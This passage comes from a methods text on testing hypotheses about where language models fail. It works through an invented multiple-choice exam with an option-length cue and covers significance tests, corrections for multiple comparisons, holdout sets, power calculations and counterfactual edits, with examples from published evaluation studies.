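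Wu and colleagues show this with BiDAF, a question-answering model of the time that picks its answer from a passage. Four of the ten researchers in their study independently suspected that BiDAF was good at recognising what kind of answer a question needs but could pick the wrong item of that kind, such as the wrong person when the question asked for a person. Wu and colleagues found 192 errors that fit this description, or 5.7% of the total, which looks like a solid pattern.

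Contrary to the distractor hypothesis, BiDAF was more accurate than usual on the full slice of questions whose passage contained a possible distractor. It gave exactly the right answer to 79% of them, compared with 68% of all questions. A fairer comparison is with all questions whose answer is a name, number or similar item, where it scored 80%, almost the same. The researchers who had believed in the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building slices like these.

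Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen item with a meaningless symbol in each of the 192 passages. BiDAF switched to the right answer in 48% of them, switched to another wrong answer in 29%, and kept choosing the same place in the text in the remaining 23%. So distractors probably contributed to many of these errors. But an explanation can be right about individual errors and still wrongly predict where the model will do badly.

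The same mistake is possible with option length. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on length, and it misses 90 four-option questions in which the longest option is wrong. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the longest one about 30 times. Someone who reads only those 30 cases may well conclude that the model picks options because they are long.

### What people make of a tidy group of errors

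In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can work out a model's weakness from a group of its errors. Their model had to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to look for groups of similar photographs on which the model made many errors. As a baseline, they drew random groups from the photographs in which the model had missed a given object.

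Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. Each group appeared as a page of 20 photographs, with the model's errors outlined in red. The participants described where they thought the model did badly and selected the photographs that fit their description. This gave 180 hypotheses about five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

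Johnson and colleagues then searched the dataset for photographs that fit each description, and found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fit the description (average, out of 20) |
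|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were as coherent as Domino's, measured by how many photographs fit the description, and participants found both much easier to describe than random errors. But about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

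Coherence also did not help to tell correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. Of the two algorithms' hypotheses, 61% were correct overall, compared with 60% of those that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs. The correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was only 0.08.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms are designed to return groups with many errors. An algorithm may therefore select the failures and leave out similar photographs that the model handles correctly. For example, it might show 15 missed giraffes standing behind fences but none of the hundred fenced giraffes that the model recognised. This is the same distractor problem, except that an algorithm has made the biased selection.

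Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group. Of the groups from the two algorithms, only 25% got the same description from all three people, and 30% got three different descriptions.

This was a small study of one image model. The exact percentages depend on the 20-point threshold, but the three methods ranked in the same order at the other thresholds the researchers tried. Text is unlikely to be easier, because most people can take in a page of photographs at a glance but not twenty exam questions with four options each.

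### Letting software propose the pattern

A reviewer can start from an error she noticed, or use one of several programs that now collect a model's errors and propose patterns. Someone can then turn those patterns into rules.

ProbeLLM, the program by Huang and colleagues, starts from benchmark questions and grows new ones from them. It either writes a question on a topic unlike those it has covered or makes a small change to an existing question, such as swapping a name. A language model writes the questions and uses web search and Python code to establish the right answers. To decide which question v to build on next, among those that grew from the same parent question u, the program calculates

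score(v) = p̂(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

Here p̂(v) is the share of questions built from v that the tested model has failed, N is the number of times the program has built on a question, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours those the program has rarely built on.

The program then groups the failures. A language model first describes how each wrong answer differed from the right one. An embedding model converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar numbers. The description is included because failures would mostly group by topic if only the question were used. An algorithm then finds clusters, and a language model writes a description of the pattern in each cluster. It works from some typical failures and some at the cluster's edge. The edge failures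 are paired with the most similar questions that the tested model got right, to keep the pattern description from being too broad.

Five annotators judged the results. When shown five failures, one of which came from a different cluster, they identified the odd one out 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples. Both scores measure coherence, which didn't predict correctness in the study by Johnson and colleagues. Huang and colleagues did not test whether ProbeLLM recovers patterns established in advance. Depending on the model tested, 32% to 51% of the failures fit no cluster.

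In one case, a model designed a library database that stored each author's name in two places, which can lead to inconsistencies. ProbeLLM's description attributes this to "pattern-matching against common schema templates". That explanation is a hypothesis that still needs testing, because a cluster of similar mistakes can't confirm that the model relied on a shortcut. ProbeLLM also searches for failures, so a high error rate on its questions doesn't mean that the model fails as often on similar questions elsewhere.

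*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) examines only failures. A language model reads each failed output and names the most important issue. It then takes the issues one at a time, adds each to an existing type or starts a new one, and produces a list of types with counts. The researchers compared the results with their own notes on 297 failures from 12 datasets. GPT-4o named the same issue as the human annotator in 66% of cases, but agreement ranged from 19% to 94% across datasets.

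GPT-4o's grouping of the issues hardly resembled the human one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.14 on the real failures and 0.73 on artificial data for which the researchers had fixed the types in advance. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the human grouping may be legitimate disagreement, since people can sort the same errors in more than one sensible way. But GPT-4o also made clear mistakes. In one task, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The tested model failed because it wrote a name in English where the reference had it in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, which could not have prevented a match.

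Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, avoid vague descriptions by having a language model write each pattern as a short Python function. They then check each function against both valid and invalid outputs. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in a specialised language called MLIR, three of these functions caught 51.7% of the invalid outputs. Another function, written for Qwen2.5-1.5B, rejects any output that begins with blank space. This works for that model because its outputs that begin this way are nearly always empty, but the function would reject many valid answers from Gemma 3 12B, which often starts with a new line. These functions detect a mistake in the output but don't identify a cue in the input that led to it.

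The most direct test of recovery comes from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, who wanted to teach users when not to rely on a model. They used datasets that already had labels, such as the school standard that a maths problem belongs to, and judged each labelled group by two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors in the dataset

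error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one in three examples wrong. Among 49 school standards, one group met this criterion for GPT-4o and contained 11.2% of its errors. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups met it and contained 37.6% of the errors. This cutoff is limited because it doesn't compare a group with the rest of the data. Every mathematics subject in the MMLU benchmark met it for GPT-3.5-turbo, which reflects the model's general weakness in mathematics more than a problem with any particular subject.

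Stringham and colleagues then checked whether four methods could rediscover these patterns from the examples. Another model scored the best match for each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. The table gives the range across up to seven combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they share | 2.86 to 4.47 |
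| D5 | Asks how the errors differ from the correct answers | 2.40 to 3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters examples by their embeddings and refines a description of each cluster | 2.40 to 3.13 |
| Mapper graphs | Builds a network of overlapping clusters and describes those with the most errors | 1.67 to 4.53 |

The simplest method did best overall. D5 also uses the successes but scored lower than the direct method in six of the seven combinations, so adding successes doesn't necessarily improve the proposals, though they are essential for testing them. The scoring doesn't penalize false patterns, so a method could do well by listing many descriptions. The known patterns were also all topics or skills, and a program that detects that a model struggles with a type of equation may not detect that it prefers long options.

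### What to write down before testing

Whether the idea came from a person or a program, the reviewer should fix four things before looking at any error rates. For the invented exam, they could be:

- The cue: the longest option has at least 20% more characters than the second longest.
- The answer it predicts: that longest option.
- The examples it applies to: the 400 questions that have the cue. The 240 cue-conflicting ones are where following it produces errors, and the 400 without the cue serve as a comparison.
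- The result that would count against it: on the cue-conflicting questions, no more than about a third of the model's wrong answers fall on the longest option, as would happen if it chose evenly among the three wrong ones.

The predicted answer is the easiest part of the hypothesis to forget. "The model struggles with long questions" may be true and useful, but it describes a difficulty, not yet a shortcut, because it doesn't predict which answer the model will give. In natural language inference, a shortcut hypothesis could be that the model answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis sentence contains "not". Every example with "not" in that sentence can then count for or against the idea.

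The question that gave the reviewer the idea can't also serve as evidence for it. One question out of 240 hardly matters, but a reviewer who reads a hundred errors before settling on a cue, or has a program cluster them, can't use any of those errors as evidence. She needs a *holdout set*, meaning examples she kept aside while forming the hypothesis. She should also record every other cue and margin she tried, because with enough candidates some will fit the errors by chance.

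## Do the errors concentrate where the cue misleads?

Suppose the reviewer of the invented exam now grades the model's answers to all 800 questions and counts the errors in each group. These are the invented results:

| Questions | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Cue-aligned (longest option right) | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Cue-conflicting (longest option wrong) | 240 | 96 | 40% |
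| All questions with the cue | 400 | 112 | 28% |

The obvious thing to do is to compare the questions that have the cue with those that don't. The *lift* of a slice is the error rate inside it minus the error rate outside it, which here is 28% − 25%, or 3 percentage points. Two batches of 400 questions will rarely have exactly the same error rate even if the cue makes no difference, so the reviewer needs to know how large a difference chance tends to produce. She can use the two-proportion z-test:

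z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p̂ is the error rate of the two groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such groups. It is about 3.1 points, so z is about 1.0. If the cue made no difference, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still occur about 34% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which means z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This gap is not significant, so a reviewer who stopped here would probably drop the idea that length matters.

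The result changes if she compares only the cue-conflicting questions with the questions that lack the cue. The error rates are then 40% and 25%, z is about 4.0, and the p-value is below 0.0001. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.5 to 22.5 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95% of repeated studies.

This barely shows in the plain comparison because the cue-aligned questions offset the cue-conflicting ones. Compared with questions without the cue, the error rate is 15 points lower on aligned questions and 15 points higher on conflicting ones. The slice has 160 aligned and 240 conflicting questions, so its average lift is 3 points. With 200 of each, the lift would have been zero, and with more aligned questions than conflicting ones, the cue would have seemed to help. The lift of the whole slice therefore depends on the exam's mix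 of questions, as does the model's total score.

Real results can cancel in the same way. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also ran their bird test with the species named in each description. GPT-4o got 10.5% of the questions wrong when all four descriptions were long, 4.2% when only the right one was long, and 19.7% when only the wrong ones were. If a test took 60% of its questions from the second condition and 40% from the third, the error rate would be about 10.4%, and length would appear to have no effect.

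Before grading, the reviewer had written down that she expected the errors in the cue-conflicting questions and would compare them with the questions without the cue. This matters because someone who makes both comparisons and reports whichever is significant has two chances of getting a significant result by luck. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses much the same comparison to screen for shortcuts, though the comparison doesn't show whether the conflicting questions are simply harder.

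### Which wrong option the model picks

The hypothesis also predicts that the model's wrong answers will favor the longest option. In the invented exam, 60 of the 96 errors on cue-conflicting questions fall on that option, compared with about 32 if the model had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Gardner and colleagues' formula for a single proportion, with an expected share of one third, gives a z of about 6.1.

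This test assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting apart from their length, which is seldom true. An exam writer may describe one really plausible mistake in more detail than two fillers, and the longest wrong option would then attract more than a third of the errors even from a reader who ignored length. If it would have attracted half of them anyway, the expected number is 48 and z falls to about 2.4, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. If students have already taken the exam, their wrong answers to the same questions are a more realistic baseline than one third, although some students also know the trick of picking the longest option.

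At the 25% error rate of the other questions, the model would have made 60 errors on the 240 conflicting questions, or 20 for each wrong option. It chose the longest option 60 times and the other two wrong options 36 times between them, slightly less than the expected 40. All the extra errors were therefore choices of the longest option, as the hypothesis predicts. If the model had merely found these questions difficult, it would more likely have made extra errors on all three wrong options.

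### Small groups and shuffled labels

The z-test relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With few questions, the curve fits badly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies and checked how often the usual 95% intervals contained the truth. With 100 questions, the intervals for a single model's accuracy contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions even less often. The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because the interval then has zero width, as if 20 right answers out of 20 proved that the model is never wrong.

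For comparing two small groups, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation. It first treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each group, updates this with the observed counts, and then draws many pairs of plausible error rates to see how their differences are distributed. Their simulations also covered Fisher's exact test, an older method that works at any sample size but tends to give wider intervals than necessary. They deliberately give no minimum number of questions for using the bell curve safely. It should cause little trouble with groups of 240 and 400 questions and error rates well away from zero, but a cue that appears in only 15 questions calls for one of the other methods.

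A *permutation test* does not rely on a bell curve. The reviewer takes the 640 questions that are either cue-conflicting or without the cue, and keeps the record of which ones the model got wrong. She then shuffles the labels thousands of times, so that each time a random 240 of the questions count as "conflicting", and recalculates the difference in error rates after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least 15 points in either direction.

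The 640 questions contain 196 errors, so a random group of 240 would contain 73.5 of them on average, but the real group contains 96. Only about one shuffle in 10,000 would give a difference that large, which agrees with the z-test. For yes-or-no labels, shuffling is unnecessary because a standard formula, the hypergeometric distribution, gives the exact probability of each possible count.

The permutation test still assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the label has nothing to do with the errors, every way of assigning it to the questions is equally likely. The assumption fails if the questions come in related groups, which is common in exams.

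### Trying many cues

So far the reviewer has tested one cue. In practice she might also check whether the model makes more errors when an option contains a number, when the question has a "not" in it, when the right answer comes last, and so on. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the cue is useless. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

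and for 20 useless cues that is 64%. For a hundred it is over 99%, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes. Someone who tests 20 cues and reports the one that worked will therefore usually have something to report.

Variants of one cue also add to the number of hypotheses tested. Measuring length in characters, words or tokens, with margins of 10%, 20% or 30%, gives nine versions of the longest-option hypothesis. These overlap heavily, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than for nine unrelated cues, but it's still higher than 5%.

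Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a well-known warning from brain research. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, gave it a task about mental states, and tested thousands of small regions of its brain one by one. Some regions appeared active, but none did after a standard correction for the number of tests.

The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 cues, each would need a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, but it makes real patterns hard to detect. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that a few false alarms among many findings often do little harm, and proposed limiting their share instead. The *false discovery rate* is the share of reported patterns that are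 false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study. A repetition with no reported patterns counts as zero.

In their procedure, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which the i-th p-value is no greater than (i/m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the analyst is willing to accept. The analyst then reports the findings up to and including that rank.

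Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the p-values were below 5%, but only three met the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for whether the patients died. With q at 5%, its Benjamini–Hochberg limit was 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.0133, so the difference in deaths was significant under this method but not under Bonferroni. None of the larger p-values met their own limits.

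They proved the guarantee for independent tests, but cues in an exam are often related. Long options, for example, tend to contain more numbers and commas. Also, q describes the findings as a group, so if an audit reports ten patterns at a false discovery rate of 10%, it doesn't follow that each has a 90% chance of being real.

The main result for the invented exam would remain significant under either correction, since a p-value below 0.0001 would pass the Bonferroni limit even if the reviewer had tried 400 other cues. But she has to count every cue she tried. Similarly, *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, applies its corrections to every pairwise comparison of models, not just those a user might want to report.

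### Checking on questions kept aside

Corrections for multiple comparisons require a count of the tests, but a reviewer reading through errors makes comparisons in her head that nobody can count. If she then tests her idea on the same questions that suggested it, she is doing what Makin and Orban de Xivry call circular analysis, which can produce a significant result from pure noise.

A holdout set prevents this but leaves less data for each step. If the reviewer split the invented exam evenly into a discovery set for forming the hypothesis and a holdout set for testing it, each half would have about 120 conflicting questions and 200 without the cue. A true difference of 15 points would then reach significance about 80% of the time in any one half, and only about 64% of the time in both. A reviewer who gets the cue from elsewhere, such as published work on length bias, doesn't need a discovery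 set and can test on the whole exam.

### Decoy cues: the JANUS audit

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combined these precautions in one procedure, JANUS, and then measured how often it goes wrong. An auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions before looking at any errors in the discovery set. JANUS then calculates the lift for each property in that set. At this stage, a property can qualify if it goes with either unusually many or unusually few errors.

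To find out what chance can do, JANUS makes *decoys*. It takes one of the real properties at random and shuffles its yes and no labels across the questions, which keeps the number of yeses but breaks any connection with the errors. It then calculates the decoy's lift in the same way. For a possible threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in size, and D(τ) the number of decoys that do as well. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is

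FDP(τ) = (L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

The numerator is the estimated number of real properties that would pass by luck, and the denominator is the number that did pass (or 1 if none did, to avoid dividing by zero). For example, if 12 of 200 decoys reach the threshold, about 0.6 of 10 real properties should reach it by chance. If six actually reach it, the estimated proportion is 0.6/6, or 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%.

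JANUS then tests the passing properties on the holdout set. It confirms a property if the lift there has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points in size, and if there are enough questions both with and without the property.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a task they had built themselves, so they knew where at least some of the errors should be. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to find a project's renewal code in a document full of tables. In the easy version, one table listed each project with its code. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, and then the subsidiary's code. Four other properties varied: whether the question named the project directly, whether the tables contained confusingly similar rows, whether the needed rows came late, and whether the tables had been flattened into running text. The list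 consisted of these five properties and five combinations of them.

The model got 102 of the 160 questions right. JANUS used half of the questions for discovery and half as the holdout set, and confirmed six properties:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, project not named | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
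| Long chain, project not named, similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows come late | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The error rates cover all 160 questions, and the lifts are in percentage points. Five of the six properties involve a long chain, so they amount to one finding. In several of the errors the model returned the vendor or the subsidiary instead of the code, as though it had stopped partway. That is a failure pattern, but the task requires a long chain, so chain length can't be a cue. The position of the rows is closer to being a cue. Repantis and colleagues treat that result as specific to their experiment.

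JANUS was also applied to samples from two public benchmarks where nobody knows the true patterns. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 84 of 150 correctly, and JANUS tested seven properties. On LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents, the model answered 56 of 115 correctly, and JANUS tested 41 properties. It confirmed none of the properties on either benchmark.

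An ordinary search for groups with high error rates would have found many. SliceLine, a program that looks for combinations of properties with high error rates, returned a group of LongBench questions on which the model failed 93% of the time. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had a discovery lift of at least 10 points. Only one of them, a high density of names and similar phrases, had a lift above the 95th percentile for decoys. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with this property, but the gap shrank to 5 points on the holdout set. We should expect such shrinkage after picking the largest of many noisy differences, whether or not a small real difference exists.

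### How often JANUS is wrong

Decoys showed no clear advantage over older methods. When Repantis and colleagues ran exact permutation tests on the same data and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, they found the same six properties in the table task and none in the benchmarks. At 5%, the procedure confirmed only two. Testing each property separately at the 5% level confirmed four. The corrected procedure at 10% confirmed more because its limit for the sixth of ten p-values is 6/10 × 0.10, or 6%.

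To measure false reports, they shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times for each audit. After such a shuffle no property has any real connection with the errors, so anything a method reports is false. The table gives the percentage of shuffles in which each method reported at least one pattern:

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after holdout |
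|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table task | 5.4 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.6 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 8.5 |

JANUS produced more false reports than the other method in every audit. The holdout check removed most of the false reports from both methods, which is a good reason to use holdout sets whether or not decoys are useful.

The 23% on LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes if its lift exceeds every decoy's. If all 141 lifts were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a real property 29% of the time (41/141). In a rerun with 1,000 decoys, the rate fell from 22.6% to 9.8% before the holdout check and from 8.4% to 3.7% after it. Repantis and colleagues say that their estimated proportion is not a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate. For a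 fixed list of yes-or-no cues, exact permutation tests followed by Benjamini–Hochberg and a holdout check seem better.

JANUS also misses most real patterns of moderate size. In a further simulation, one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%, and the others had no effect. With the sample sizes of the three audits, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 5 points at most 1% of the time, one of 10 points between 1.5% and 3.7% of the time, and one of 15 points between 3.8% and 9.7% of the time. It confirmed the difference 80% of the time only when the difference reached 36 to 37 points for the two smaller lists of properties and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2.

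If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured difference on the holdout set will fall below the 10-point minimum about half the time, however many questions the set contains.

The lift in JANUS compares all questions that have a property with all questions that don't, so on the invented exam it depends on how the property is defined. If the property is "one option is clearly the longest", the slice contains both the aligned and the conflicting questions, and the lift is 3 points. A holdout lift of that size would fail the 10-point minimum. If the property is "one option is clearly the longest and it is wrong", the slice contains only the 240 conflicting questions. The other 560 questions have 116 errors, so the lift is 40% − 20.7%, or about 19 points. This is more than the 15 points found earlier because the comparison group now includes the cue-aligned questions, which the shortcut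 makes easier. Leaving those questions out of the audit brings the lift back to 15 points. The second definition uses the answer key but not the model's answers, so it doesn't break the rule against looking at errors first.

### How many questions are enough

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. The usual target is 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with two groups of equal size, the number of questions needed in each group is approximately

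n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and the 0.84 from the 80% target. To distinguish 25% from 40%, each group needs about 150 questions. To distinguish 25% from 30%, it needs about 1,250. The difference is a third as large, and since it enters the formula squared, the number of questions grows by a factor of more than eight.

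The invented exam has 240 conflicting questions and 400 without the cue. That gives a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point difference but only about a 28% chance of detecting a 5-point one. A reviewer should do this calculation before grading, using the smallest difference she would care about rather than the one she hopes to find. If the exam is too small to detect that difference reliably, she can look for more questions with the cue or accept that she will only find large differences.

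Asking each question several times also makes the score more precise, up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the uncertainty in a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the model's answers. Repeated answers reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. The reviewer should average the repeated answers to each question, because they don't count as separate questions.

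Miller also advises against lowering the randomness of the model's answers to get a steadier score. With the same even spread of difficulty, always taking the most probable answer turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and the variation between questions triples.

### Near-duplicate questions

The formulas above treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. This assumption often fails for exams, because several questions may refer to the same passage, or the author may have written one question and changed the numbers to make three more. A model that gets one of them wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

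Survey researchers handle this with the *design effect*, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to evaluations:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of questions in a related group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect (DEFF) gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Suppose all the questions in the invented exam came in sets of four variants. If results within each set were perfectly correlated, DEFF would be 4, the 240 conflicting questions would be as informative as 60 independent ones, and z would fall from 4.0 to about 2.0, which is barely significant. With a correlation of 0.5, DEFF would be 2.5, the 240 questions would be as informative as 96 independent ones, and z would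 be about 2.5.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP is about as informative as a test with a ninth as many questions, all independent. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

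The adjusted standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least about 50 groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals for small evaluations with related questions.

Near-duplicates can also spoil a holdout check. If two of the four variants land in the discovery set and two in the holdout set, a quirk of that one question will appear in both and look like a confirmed pattern. Whoever splits the exam should therefore keep related questions in the same set.

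### When nothing passes

A p-value above 5% doesn't by itself show whether the cue has no effect or the exam was too small to reveal one, as Makin and Orban de Xivry stress. For example, JANUS found no significant differences on LongBench v2, but it would have missed a single true difference of 15 points there about 96% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's errors on that benchmark have no pattern. The list of properties might also have left out the one that matters.

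A confidence interval is more useful here than a yes-or-no verdict. For the plain comparison in the invented exam, 28% against 25%, the interval runs from about −3 to +9 points. That range includes zero, but also differences that would matter to anyone choosing a model. If the interval had run from −2 to +2, the reviewer could have ruled out a difference in overall error rates of more than 2 points. She still could not have ruled out a shortcut, because a large harm on conflicting questions and a large benefit on aligned ones can cancel out in the overall rate.

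The same caution applies to comparing models. Suppose a second model got 75 of the 240 conflicting questions wrong and, like the first, 100 of the 400 without the cue. Its difference would be about 6 points, with a z of 1.7. The first model's difference of 15 points is significant and this one isn't, but that doesn't show that the models differ in their reliance on length. The two differences are only about 9 points apart, and the z for that gap is about 1.6 if the two models' errors are independent.

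## Does the model use the cue, or does the cue only accompany hard questions?

The model in the invented exam makes more errors on the cue-conflicting questions than on those without the cue, and in all the extra errors it chooses the longest option. A preference for long options would explain this. But the exam's author may write longer wrong options when the topic is subtle. A question about the exceptions to a legal rule, for example, might need a long wrong option to spell out a common misunderstanding. A model that ignored length could get more of these questions wrong because the law is harder, and choose the long option because it had learned the same misunderstanding.

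Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. A third factor, here the subtlety of the topic, leads to both the long option and the error, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other. More questions by the same author would make the association more certain but wouldn't show whether the long option causes the error. The reviewer could compare only questions that students find equally hard, but this controls for difficulty for students and not for anything she hasn't measured.

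In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a test with a known confounder for reward models, which score language models' responses during training. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The reward model penalised typos, so comparing average scores made it seem to penalise opening vowels. The more typos they added, the larger this apparent penalty became.

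### Comparing each question with itself

A reviewer can test whether the model uses the cue by making a *counterfactual edit*, a small change that adds or removes the cue without changing the right answer. The reviewer asks the model both versions of the question and compares its answers. The topic and answer key are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference. Pfungst ran a similar test on the horse Clever Hans when he used blinders to block its view of the questioner and kept the questions the same.

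Paired edits of this kind became common in language research around 2020. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave a causal definition of a spurious pattern, as one that could change without changing which label applies. In their words, "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews while keeping each one coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. The film's genre, which correlated with sentiment in the original data, stayed the same.

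A neural network trained on original reviews labelled 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. After training on both kinds, it labelled 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones correctly. BERT, a stronger model of the time, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed similar edits for test data. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly altered copies of one test example, usually with a different right answer. For instance, one example pairs two photographs with the statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25 percentage points lower on them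 than on the original tests. Writing roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

Contrast sets change the right answer but keep the artifacts, so a model that relies on an artifact repeats its old answer, which is now wrong. A counterfactual edit, as used here, changes the cue but keeps the right answer, so a model that relies on the cue changes its answer. Both tests can expose a shortcut, but only the counterfactual edit identifies the cue, since a failure on a contrast set shows only that the model missed a change that altered the right answer.

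Gardner and colleagues add that good results on a contrast set can't confirm that a model understands the task, because nobody can write every possible variation. Counterfactual edits have the same limit. If shortening an option doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still rely on other cues.

### The invented exam after editing

Suppose the reviewer now shortens the longest option in each of the 240 cue-conflicting questions, keeping its meaning as far as she can. She uses her counting rule to check that no other option has become clearly the longest. The model answers the edited questions, with these invented results:

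| | Chooses the option when short | Chooses another when short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the option when long | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Chooses another when long | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 33 | 207 | 240 |

The *cue effect* is how much more often the model gives the answer the cue points to when the cue is present than when it is absent. Here the model chooses the option in 25% of questions when the option is long and in about 14% when it is short, so the cue effect is about 11 percentage points.

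The earlier z-test for two separate groups of questions doesn't suit this comparison because the same 240 questions appear on both sides. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions on which the two versions give different results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the other pairs carry no information about the difference, and that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item. If the edit had no effect, a switch away from the option would be as likely as a switch towards it. With b switches one way and c the other, the statistic is

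χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

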